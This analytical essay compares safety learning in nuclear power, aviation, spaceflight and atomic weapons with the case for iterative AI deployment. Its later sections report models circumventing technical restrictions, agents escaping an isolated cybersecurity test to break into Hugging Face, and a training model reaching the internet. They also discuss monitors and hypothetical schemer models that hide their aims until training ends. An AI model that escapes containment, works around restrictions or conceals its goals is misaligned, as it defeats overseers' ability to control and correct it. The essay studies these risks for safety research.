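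In *Averting Catastrophe* (1988, first published in 1986), Morone and Woodhouse gave early caution a larger role. They asked why the United States had suffered no catastrophe from technologies such as toxic chemicals, nuclear power and genetic engineering, despite some close calls. In their view, trial and error works well if errors do bearable harm and people find out about them promptly and clearly. Where a technology does not meet these conditions, regulators can sometimes create them by starting with strict limits that keep errors small, deliberately testing the worst fears, and then relaxing or tightening the limits as they learn.

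Their best example is recombinant DNA research, in which scientists move genes from one organism to another. In the mid-1970s many people feared that an altered bacterium might escape and cause an epidemic. The US National Institutes of Health banned six classes of experiment and required laboratories to contain the rest. Researchers then simulated the worst cases under controlled conditions. The results were reassuring, and over several years the agency dropped all the bans and most of the containment rules.

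This record is less reassuring than it looks. Morone and Woodhouse studied only the United States, where no catastrophe had happened. In India, a leak from a pesticide plant at Bhopal had killed several thousand people in 1984. They acknowledged that luck and delayed harm might explain part of the American record. Gene splicing may also have been nearly harmless from the start, in which case the early limits prevented no disasters. The limits were still sensible, because nobody knew at the time whether gene splicing was safe, and the main burden on researchers was a delay of a few years.

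### How reactor designers tried to make errors survivable

The first regulators of American reactors assumed that designers and operators would make mistakes, so they tried to keep the consequences away from the public. They put most early reactors in the Idaho desert. When General Electric wanted to build one near Schenectady, New York, its scientists proposed enclosing it in a gas-tight steel sphere. Neither distance nor a heavy shell could protect a submarine's crew, so naval reactor designers concentrated on preventing accidents by using wide safety margins and duplicate equipment. By the late 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then regulated the industry, required commercial plants both to prevent accidents and to protect the public if one happened. Engineers call this defence in depth, which means using several independent safeguards that must all fail before harm occurs.

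Larger reactors soon weakened this arrangement. The largest reactor operating in the early 1960s produced 200 megawatts, but by 1966 companies were ordering reactors six times as powerful. If the core of such a reactor overheated and melted, it might break through the containment building. The AEC could no longer guarantee containment, so from 1967 it relied mainly on preventing meltdowns.

Morone and Woodhouse show that this shift required a different kind of knowledge. While regulators could trust the containment building, they only had to work out the worst a meltdown could do to it. Once they could no longer trust it, they had to foresee every sequence of faults that might cause a meltdown. Melting a large reactor on purpose would not have settled the matter, because a meltdown can take many courses and one test would reveal only one.

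### What changed after three accidents

At Three Mile Island, on 28 March 1979, operators faced a sequence of events that regulators had not foreseen. The reactor shut down after a routine fault, but a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Because of a misleading instrument, the operators thought the valve had closed. They believed there was too much water in the reactor, so they turned off the emergency supply. More than two hours passed before they realised their mistake, and about half the core melted. The containment building kept in most of the radioactive material, and the average dose to people within fifty miles was less than 1 per cent of what they receive from natural sources in a year.

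A similar accident had nearly happened in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. They found the open valve after about twenty minutes, while the reactor was at low power, and avoided serious damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, warned colleagues that other operators might make the same mistake, but the company did not pass the warning on to Three Mile Island in time. Five years earlier, the same weakness in sharing lessons had kept United's warning from reaching TWA's pilots.

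American power companies responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. INPO collects reports of faults from every plant and circulates the lessons. It also sends teams, which include staff from other companies, to inspect and grade each plant, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. As Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other*, his 1994 book about INPO, companies had a strong reason to cooperate, because another accident at the worst-run plant might have led the public to demand that all the plants close.

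In 2010 INPO's president, James Ellis, reported that a typical plant had gone from about seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to none. Operators had also gained realistic simulators, and regulators had imposed many new rules, so INPO wasn't responsible for all of the improvement. Fewer shutdowns don't necessarily mean fewer disasters. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water.

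The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a badly run test. Its control rods had graphite tips that could briefly speed up the nuclear reaction as the rods went in, so an attempt to shut the reactor down could make its power surge. Soviet engineers had seen this effect at another plant in 1983 but had not corrected it. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months. Later, 20,000 thyroid cancers were found in people who had been under 18 at the time of the accident, and a United Nations committee attributed about 5,000 of them to it, according to Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* After the explosion, Soviet engineers modified the remaining reactors of this type, and in 1989 operators from around the world founded an association to share experience.

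In 2011, a tsunami of about 14 metres hit the Fukushima plant in Japan, whose owner had prepared for a wave of less than 6. Three reactor cores melted after the flood disabled nearly all the emergency generators at once. The three hydraulic systems on United Flight 232 had also failed together. The owner had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, and was still studying the risk when the tsunami hit. Japan has since replaced its regulator, and American companies have bought portable pumps and generators that they can bring to a plant in an emergency.

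In all three cases, someone had seen the danger, or something close to it, before the accident. The main difficulty was getting people to act on the warning.

### What the accident statistics show

*Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) counts four core melts in the 14,766 reactor-years that the world's power reactors had run by the end of 2011, or one per 3,700 reactor-years. With so few events, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 1,400 to one in 13,500. A 1975 American government study had estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. If that had been right for all reactors, the chance of four or more melts by the end of 2011 would have been about 1 in 145.

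That comparison is a little unfair, because the 1975 study covered typical American designs. Specialists also note that many such studies consider only faults that begin inside the plant, which would exclude a tsunami. The number of accidents also depends on judgement. Rose and Sweeting count Fukushima's three melted cores as one event and include a 1967 accident in Scotland that melted fuel in a single channel, but they leave out two similar accidents at Saint-Laurent in France, in 1969 and 1980. Adding those would raise the rate to about one in 2,500, while counting only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima would lower it to one in 4,900.

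Four core melts are too few to show a trend, so Rose and Sweeting looked for evidence of learning in lists that also included smaller accidents. In a list compiled by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, the accident rate fell from 0.01 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010. At that pace the rate halves about every 36 years, four times as long as for airline deaths. In a shorter list from the *Guardian* newspaper, the rate stopped falling after the first few years. Neither list is complete. Governments must report significant events to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but the public can see the reports for only twelve months. The United States has more than three times as many listed accidents per reactor-year as other countries, perhaps only because accidents there are easier to find out about.

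*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015), the most detailed study of losses, collected 174 accidents and estimated the cost of each, including $6 million for every death. Accidents costing at least $20 million became less frequent per reactor from the 1970s and dropped markedly after Chernobyl, but the later decline was too small to distinguish from chance. By 2015 there was about one a year worldwide. The median loss among these accidents fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. Part of that fall may be because companies reported more small accidents after Three Mile Island.

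The largest losses did not shrink in the same way. For accidents after 1980, the share that cost more than *x* million dollars roughly follows this formula:

*P*(loss > *x*) = (20/*x*)^0.55

About 8 per cent of these accidents should therefore cost more than $2 billion. Accidents that cost ten times as much are only about three and a half times as rare, so the rarest accidents account for most of the total cost. Fukushima alone made up nearly 60 per cent of losses since 1946. An industry with losses like these could prevent nine out of ten accidents and still gain little if the remaining one were the largest.

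Wheatley and colleagues also found signs that the biggest radiation releases were even larger than such a curve predicts. They call these outliers "dragon-kings" and suggest that beyond some point an accident runs out of control. The evidence is weak because it rests on four of 15 events. One of the four is Three Mile Island, which released mostly gases that disperse without building up in people or food, so the amount released is a poor measure of the harm.

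Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette's forecasts are just as uncertain. In 2015 they estimated a 50% chance of another loss as large as Fukushima's within 50 years. After they enlarged their collection to 216 events, they estimated the same chance over 60 to 150 years. In 2015 they had also estimated a 50% chance of a loss as large as Three Mile Island's within ten years. None occurred, but that outcome was as likely as not under their model, so it is hardly evidence against it.

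Near misses may be a better source of information, as they were at Washington's airport. *The ETH Zurich Curated Nuclear Events Database* gives researchers open access to records of 1,250 events, chosen partly because they might have led to something worse. In a related study, *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power*, Ayoub and Sornette (2022) attribute 95 per cent of the risk to causes outside the plant's own systems. They calculate that new designs that address these causes could reduce accidents on Fukushima's scale to about one every 300 years worldwide.

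### Why reactors can't earn trust as airliners do

John Downer credits the reliability of airliners to slowly changing designs and enormous service experience. He argues in the same book that reactors can't become reliable in this way. Only about 440 reactors exist, in many designs, and even those of the same design differ from site to site. By the end of 2011, reactors had run for a total of about 130 million hours, which airlines now fly in about a year and a half. Today's reactors would have to run for nearly 7,000 years without a large release of radiation to show by experience alone that such releases happen less than once in a million reactor-years.

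Downer is right about whole reactors, but operators gain experience much faster with parts such as pumps and valves, and can learn from their failures. Countries can also build many reactors to one design, as France did. This makes each lesson useful at more reactors, though each flaw also affects more of them. After inspectors found cracks in the pipes of one French reactor in late 2021, the operator had to shut down about a dozen others to check or repair them, during a European energy crisis.

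### Are some accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow used Three Mile Island as the model for a general theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He started from the premise that small failures in some technologies can combine in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators can't understand at the time. He added that some technologies are also tightly coupled, meaning that steps follow each other so quickly, and with so little slack, that there is no time to work out what is wrong.

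Perrow then argued that no organisation can manage both features well. Unforeseen combinations require people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires people to strictly follow a plan made in advance. Extra safeguards don't solve the problem, because they add parts that can interact. He concluded that serious accidents in such systems are inevitable, however rare, and that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, because accidents with them could be catastrophic.

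The weak point in Perrow's theory is its claim that accidents are "inevitable". Any risk above zero will produce an accident eventually, whether it takes ten years or ten million, and the theory does not give a rate. Airliners have many interacting parts and little slack, yet flying became 39 times safer in about half a century. Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *How safe is nuclear power?*, say that their results support Perrow, but a count of core melts can't show why they happened. The central problem at Fukushima was a wave much higher than the defences, not an obscure interaction.

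Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley challenged Perrow's claim about organisations. They studied air traffic control, a nuclear plant and US Navy aircraft carriers, which they called high-reliability organisations. On a carrier, officers normally give the orders, but during landings authority shifts to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop a landing. So people can follow a strict plan and still depart from it when they need to.

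These researchers chose organisations that already had good records, so they could not show that other organisations with the same habits stay safe. Carrier crews also practise on thousands of real landings, and the ship survives most of the failed ones. Morone and Woodhouse considered air traffic control an exception, because controllers have nearly complete information and things can go wrong in only a limited number of ways.

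Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using records of near misses with American nuclear weapons. The military had every reason to be careful and plenty of money, so the Berkeley researchers' theory should have fit this case well. Instead, Sagan found a long list of dangerous events. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the alarm to signal fighters with nuclear weapons to take off. An officer drove onto the runway, flashing his headlights, to stop them.

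Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile launched from Cuba. A test tape simulating such an attack was running just as a satellite came over the horizon. Some safeguards created new dangers. In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs was circling near an early-warning radar in Greenland so that commanders could tell an attack on the radar from a breakdown. The bomber crashed near the radar. If the crash had also knocked out the radar, commanders might have mistaken the accident for an attack.

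Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained these events better. His evidence shows that false alarms were common and that officials often covered up mistakes instead of learning from them. It is less clear how close any of the events came to starting a war, because somebody or something intervened each time. The absence of an accidental nuclear war is not very reassuring. About 77 years have passed since a second country acquired the bomb, and going that long without an accidental war is compatible with a rate as high as one every 26 years.

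### Succeeding at the first attempt

Engineers sometimes get a dangerous technology right the first time. The Wright brothers knew that losing control in the air could kill them, as it had killed the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal in 1896. The Roots of Progress' *Developing a technology with safety in mind* describes how they put off adding an engine until they had solved control. They flew gliders from the ground like kites, and when they went up themselves they stayed low over soft sand. Published tables of wing data proved unreliable, so they built a wind tunnel to make their own measurements. They had made hundreds of controlled glides by the time they first flew with an engine in December 1903.

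Flying the gliders could not reveal faults in parts they didn't have, such as propellers. In 1908 a propeller on Orville Wright's aircraft cracked and a wire to the rudder came loose. The aircraft crashed, killing his passenger, Thomas Selfridge.

Before the first Moon landing, in July 1969, NASA also rehearsed much of the mission. It flew its Saturn V rocket twice without a crew, and two engines shut down early on the second flight. Astronauts then tested the main spacecraft around the Earth, flew it around the Moon, tried out the lander in Earth orbit and took the lander to within about 15 kilometres of the lunar surface. Less than two weeks before the launch, instructors set off a computer alarm in a simulated landing, and flight controllers abandoned the landing unnecessarily. They then worked out which alarms they could safely ignore, so when similar alarms sounded during the real descent,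 they let the astronauts continue.

The deadliest accident of the Apollo programme happened during a test that NASA had not considered hazardous. In January 1967 the crew of Apollo 1 were rehearsing on the launch pad, in a cabin full of pure oxygen, when a fire started. The hatch opened inwards, so the pressure of the hot gas held it shut, and all three men died. NASA had used pure oxygen on earlier spacecraft without a fire. After the accident it replaced flammable materials, fitted a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, and added nitrogen to the cabin air on the pad. Because the fire happened on the ground, investigators could examine the whole spacecraft, which would have been impossible if it had burned on the way to the Moon.

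In 1942, when physicists were planning the first atomic bomb, Edward Teller raised a danger that they could not test in stages. He wondered whether the explosion could heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, releasing enough heat to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was virtually impossible. *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, gave a fuller argument a year after the first explosion.

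The reaction could spread only if fusion heated the air faster than the air lost heat as radiation. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse at such temperatures, so the three physicists assumed roughly the highest rate they thought possible. Even at that rate, the air would lose heat at least about 1.6 times as fast as it gained it, whatever the temperature. The margin was smallest at temperatures far beyond what the planned bombs could produce in a large volume of air. The physicists still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

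Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in March 1954, shows how such calculations can fail. Scientists at Los Alamos predicted an explosion of about 6 megatons, but it reached 15. They had expected lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the bomb, to contribute almost nothing, but fast neutrons split it and produced tritium, a powerful fusion fuel. Radioactive fallout sickened people on inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The American test of a large hydrogen device in 1952 could not have revealed the mistake because its fuel was liquid deuterium without any lithium.

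The physicists who studied whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere did not need to know the exact fusion rate, because they assumed the worst case. The designers of Castle Bravo relied on a best estimate, which had to include every reaction that mattered, and they missed one involving lithium-7. A worst-case calculation is therefore usually safer than a best estimate, although it can also fail if it omits a whole process.

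In the successful cases, engineers had either inexpensive tests that closely resembled the dangerous case or a theory reliable enough to rule the danger out. Such tests were available for gene splicing, but engineers have only partial versions of both for large reactors. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds a similar pattern in regulation, which has tended to work better where people understand how a technology could cause harm, even if the technology is new.

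These examples are famous partly because they ended well, so we can't tell from them how often such preparation succeeds. Lilienthal also prepared carefully, measuring the lift of different wings, building his own hill to jump from and making about 2,000 glides. But each glide put his life at risk, and he steered by shifting his weight, which was not enough to recover when his glider stalled about 15 metres above the ground.

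## The argument that AI safety can be reached step by step

The Wright brothers could learn to control a powered aircraft by flying gliders, because the two behave alike in the ways that matter for control. OpenAI's case for iterative deployment rests on a similar idea. Today's AI systems are supposed to be safe enough to learn from, and similar enough to later and more dangerous ones for the lessons to be useful. OpenAI does not set the argument out formally, but it needs at least four premises:

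1. Powerful AI arrives through a series of systems, each similar to the one before.
2. When one of these systems fails, people can see the failure.
3. What they learn from it also applies to later systems.
4. They can correct the problem before a new system makes the correction obsolete.

The argument also assumes that every failure along the way is survivable, which Yudkowsky denies. OpenAI itself qualifies the argument. It calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones, and says it may have to limit some models to secure testing or to trusted users.

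### Does AI capability grow without jumps?

OpenAI uses GPT-2 to illustrate its old belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive in a single leap. GPT-2 was a language model from 2019 that could write a few coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI at first withheld the full version for fear of misuse. The company now explains that if AGI were going to arrive suddenly, developers could prepare only by treating weak systems as though they were dangerous.

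Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes this account, according to *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). He took part in the discussions about GPT-2 and says that none of the caution depended on expecting a leap. He considers the release an early case of iterative deployment, because OpenAI put the model out in stages and shared what it learned at each one. The order of events supports him, since some journalists saw a demonstration first, the public then got a partial version, and the full model followed months later.

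The disagreement matters because OpenAI's account makes caution look like the result of a mistaken forecast. Brundage fears that the company will now want overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it delays a release. Smooth progress would let developers learn between releases, but they would still have to work out how much evidence of safety they need before each one.

MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* points out that smooth progress need not be slow either. The response gives its author's views rather than the institute's. OpenAI expects AI to change the world more than the past five centuries have, and a change that large could be unmanageable even if it were predictable. The response slightly overstates its case by describing centuries of change squeezed into a few years, since OpenAI wrote only that the transformation would start within a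 few years.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, makes the more careful assumption that general capability rises fairly smoothly as developers put in more computing power, data and research effort. It does not assume that capability rises smoothly over calendar time, since those inputs might themselves grow explosively. Its approach can tolerate sudden gains that are rare, confined to a narrow skill, and too small to take a model from helpless to reliable in one step.

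Their main reason resembles the explanation for the smooth fall in airline deaths. Thousands of researchers work on separate parts of the problem, so a breakthrough in one part speeds up overall progress only a little. They also cite evidence from AI. Researchers have used smaller models to predict average scores across many tests fairly well, and Shah and colleagues found only a few tasks on which performance leapt from chance to above 90 per cent. In two clear examples of such leaps, the new model involved about ten times as much computing power as the previous one.

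Whether recent AI progress looks continuous depends on the measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, combines many tests into a single capabilities index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, and a September 2026 update gives a rate of about 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score began rising faster in 2024 and has risen at a steady rate since.

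Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, give a very different impression. People can solve all of the puzzles. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI score was 0.5 per cent when the test launched in March 2026, 30 per cent in July and 62.7 per cent in early September.

Steady improvement can produce a jump like this if a task requires many correct steps in a row. Suppose a puzzle takes 50 moves and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each move right 90 per cent of the time will solve the puzzle 0.5 per cent of the time (0.9 to the power of 50). At 99 per cent per move, it will succeed 61 per cent of the time. This may not be what happened with ARC-AGI-3, but it shows how the same progress can look smooth on one measure and abrupt on another.

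For safety, the abrupt measure often matters more. A break-in that needs 50 correct steps is hardly a threat at 90 per cent reliability per step, but a serious one at 99 per cent. Shah and colleagues concede that people often care about success at the whole task, and that researchers may identify the smooth measure only in hindsight.

Capability can also jump without a new model. OpenAI's newest flagship, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7 per cent, but it scored 99.9 per cent the same day when the foundation ran it with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing its working memory. Shah and colleagues worry that outsiders could discover an improvement of this kind after release, giving many users abilities that nobody had tested. So the evidence supports gradual progress in broad averages, but a safety team watching for one dangerous skill may get only a few months' warning.

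### Can people see the failures?

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) is the company's best example of iterative deployment. It describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. Previous models had usually stopped when they met a technical restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. Some of its actions looked acceptable individually but were unacceptable as a sequence.

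OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained them to do better. It also built a monitor that follows a whole task instead of checking each action separately, and can pause the work and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged what they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

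This is a working learning loop. But OpenAI assessed its own work and did not say how many tasks the model had done, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate from a few quiet weeks.

On the day it published this account, OpenAI found that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, about a week earlier. The agents had been taking a cybersecurity test that was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI had concluded that starting with limited access lets a developer find problems while they are still small. The break-in shows that restricting who may use a model does not necessarily restrict what the model can reach. The failure was noticed, but Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

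The attack also suggests that OpenAI had not applied an earlier lesson widely enough. Weeks before, it had seen a model get around its restrictions and had built a monitor for internal use in response, but the test was apparently not watched as closely. Similarly, the warning from Davis-Besse went unused before the accident at Three Mile Island. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) accepts that the company should not rely on isolation alone.

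OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all trial-and-error training and all testing of its most advanced models. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack through the new system and found that it would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the engineers already knew what to look for. A fairer test came in September, when a model in training reached the live internet through a network fault. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

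People outside the company see much less. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging that the July attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If the allegation is right, the public knew about only a small fraction of these incidents.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four outside organisations would examine the company's models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, will test whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning of a model that was secretly working against it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes this but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo's question is crucial to this premise, because everything OpenAI corrected in July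 was something it had noticed.

### Do the lessons carry over?

AI designs are less stable than aircraft designs. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts aircraft software, which does not change after certification, with AI systems, which developers keep changing by retraining them or connecting them to new tools. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are small. He was not convinced that the changes between OpenAI's systems would be that small.

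Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, is more hopeful. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) he predicts that future systems will largely be scaled-up versions of current ones, so researchers can develop safety methods on today's models. For the same reason, he thinks a method that shows no sign of working now probably won't work later.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, thinks current models are fairly well aligned but worries about later ones. He argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that developers have so far faced only the easy version of the problem. People can still tell whether a model did something wrong by reading a record of its actions. Once a model's work is too complex for them to judge, they can't tell which behaviour to correct.

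Today's misbehaving models are also easy to catch, because they often write down their bad intentions in their reasoning and researchers can provoke the misbehaviour with invented scenarios. Hubinger argues that this may change because a language model can play many characters, including a brilliant schemer who hides its aims. A weak model plays the schemer too badly to do well in training, so training favours other characters. A stronger model could play it well, and the same training might then favour it. Success with weak models would be poor evidence about strong ones, because the schemer had never been competitive in the weak models.

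Hubinger worries most about training models by trial and error on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business. Gaining money and influence helps with almost any such task, so the training may reward a desire for them. A model with aims of its own would then have a reason to behave well until training ended. At the start of 2024 he put the chance that this would prove catastrophic at 20 to 25 per cent. Nearly two years later he thought that developers had done too little of this training for anyone to know whether it would. He had meanwhile become less worried that learning to predict text would by itself produce a misaligned model, cutting his estimate from 5–10 per cent to 1–5 per cent as models grew without this happening.

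OpenAI's July case, which came after Hubinger wrote, partly supports each side. Longer tasks led to failures that tests designed for shorter tasks had missed, so the earlier lessons applied only in part. But the model openly described at least some of what it was doing, so these failures were still the kind that is easy to detect. The case can't show what a model that concealed its aims would have done.

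MIRI's reply to OpenAI adds that the company once expected its own methods to stop working. In 2023 OpenAI announced that techniques based on human supervision would not scale to superintelligence, because people could not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI now hopes AI can help with the supervision. It has found that criticisms written by a model help people notice flaws in another model's work, though it says nobody has yet proved that this approach will extend to superintelligence.

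### Do fixes arrive in time?

AI developers can distribute a correction faster than companies in almost any other industry. An airline has to bring each aircraft into a hangar, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every user at once. It can't do this for models that people have downloaded, and other organisations may be slow to protect themselves. Barak gives the example of MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file. Researchers knew of weaknesses in it by 1996 and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020.

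The time to find a correction may be short. In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model that it treated, as a precaution, as having "High" ability in cybersecurity. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had reached the next level, "Critical", which means that, given the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Less than seven months therefore passed before a model exceeded the level that the earlier safeguards were designed for, whereas terrain warnings took decades to reach nearly every airliner.

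AI may also speed up its own development. Shah and colleagues present a simple model in which AI does all the research and the supply of computing power, *c*, stays fixed:

*dA*/*dt* = *θ* × *c*^*λ* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI software, *θ* is a constant, *λ* measures how much extra research effort helps, and *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. If *λ* is larger than *β*, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. The best data come from computer chess, where economists estimated the ratio *λ*/*β* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That suggests a slowdown but doesn't rule out acceleration. Estimates for other kinds of software are mostly above 1, but they are too uncertain to show whether progress would accelerate. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so it makes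 acceleration look easier than it is.

Shah and colleagues reply that AI would speed up safety research too. This helps only with the parts of the work that AI can speed up. Suppose a new generation of models arrives every 12 months, and correcting a serious fault takes 8 months of research and 2 months of observing the corrected model in use. If AI makes all research ten times as fast, a new generation arrives every 1.2 months. The research on the fault then takes 0.8 months, but the observation still takes 2. Two more generations will arrive before the correction is finished, whereas without the speedup it would have been ready two months before the next generation.

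Developers can avoid this by delaying the next system. After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news report. The company also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. So whether fixes arrive in time is partly up to developers. A company that waits until its safeguards are ready makes the premise true for its own models, but it may lose customers to one that doesn't.

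### Does AI safety need a breakthrough?

Barak compares AI safety to computer security, where defenders rely on many layers of protection and on dull preparations such as a way to send out fixes. He doesn't expect a single brilliant insight to make AI safe. He also doesn't think safety will come on its own, and he doubts that AI developers have the 50 years that aviation needed.

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, who study AI safety as a problem of complex systems, extend the list beyond technology to safety budgets, competition, deadlines and, above all, an organisation's attitude to safety. These factors matter even if nobody can trace a particular accident to them, just as smoking causes cancer even though a doctor can't always say that it caused a given patient's. The many separate improvements in anaesthesia are consistent with this view.

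The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that people can keep control of AI with ordinary engineering, such as circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety limit and permissions that give each system access only to what its task requires. They call deception by AI "a mere engineering problem", partly because developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to catch it.

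Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and to demand good performance on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones. Hospitals have had reason to be careful, because one widely used program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. But they assume that the risks arise mainly when people use AI, not while companies develop it. The Hugging Face attack counts against this assumption, because the failure began in a developer's own test, where customers' caution could not have prevented it.

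In *Putting up Bumpers*, Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman proposes a method that relies openly on trial and error. He compares safeguards to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers train a model, then look for signs of misalignment in several largely independent ways. If they find any, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. Once the model passes, they release it gradually and keep monitoring it. Bowman thinks about half a dozen good detection methods would be enough for the first systems that match human experts, without any deeper theory.

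He admits that repeated attempts can select for a misaligned model that passes the tests. Suppose that one training attempt in 100 produces a misaligned model that every test misses, and that the tests catch all other misaligned models. If half of all attempts produce an aligned model, the developers will need about two attempts, and the model that passes has a 2 per cent chance of being misaligned (1 in 51). If only one attempt in 100 produces an aligned model, they will need about 50 attempts, and the chance rises to 50 per cent, even though the tests are equally good. Developers should therefore trust a pass less when it follows a long run of failures.

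All these proposals depend on the safeguards failing independently, unlike the three hydraulic systems on United Flight 232, which failed together. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) calculate that ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail once in ten billion times if they were independent, but one time in ten if they shared every weakness. They compare seven alignment techniques and tentatively conclude that the techniques share many weaknesses, though by no means all.

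Researchers who think that trial and error will eventually stop working want methods that work even when a model's behaviour doesn't reveal whether it is safe. Hubinger expects that developers will eventually need a training method they can trust in advance, because they won't be able to check the result. He supports many lines of work, including deliberately building misaligned models to practise on, but he considers interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, important. He argues that a more capable model can pretend more convincingly during a test, but that it is not clear that it can avoid thinking about the fact that it is pretending.

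Barak considers interpretability useful but neither sufficient nor necessary. He suspects that AI models are inherently messy inside, so any description simple enough to understand will be wrong too often to rely on. The two views are closer in practice than they sound. Business Today reports that the first layer of OpenAI's new monitoring already looks for patterns in a model's internal activity, with other checks behind it.

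Other researchers want guarantees of safety. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose combining a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a method of verifying that an AI system meets that standard. Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" would instead reduce the danger by explaining observations and answering questions without pursuing goals in the world. Dung and Mai note that a proof may use too narrow a definition of safety, and that companies may not adopt a provably safe system if it performs worse. The model of the world used in a proof can also be incomplete, just as the designers of Castle Bravo left out a reaction in lithium-7. Shah and colleagues chose methods that fit current AI partly because they doubted that stronger guarantees would be ready in time.

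The history of other technologies doesn't settle this dispute. Engineers made boilers safer while they still disagreed about why boilers exploded, but the physicists who worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere needed a theory before the first test. Hubinger uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale of how hard AI safety might be, which puts the steam engine near the easy end and the Apollo programme further up. He thinks developers will cope if they only have to train away faults they can easily detect, but that the evidence so far doesn't rule out a harder problem.

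If nobody knows which case applies, developers could wait until someone does, as MIRI's reply urges. It argues that a company building something it thinks might cause human extinction should have to show that it won't. Bowman answers that a definitive solution could take many years, and that Anthropic can't count on having that long while its competitors keep going and governments regulate so little. That is a good reason for one company to prepare for a rushed schedule, but it doesn't show that the schedule is safe.

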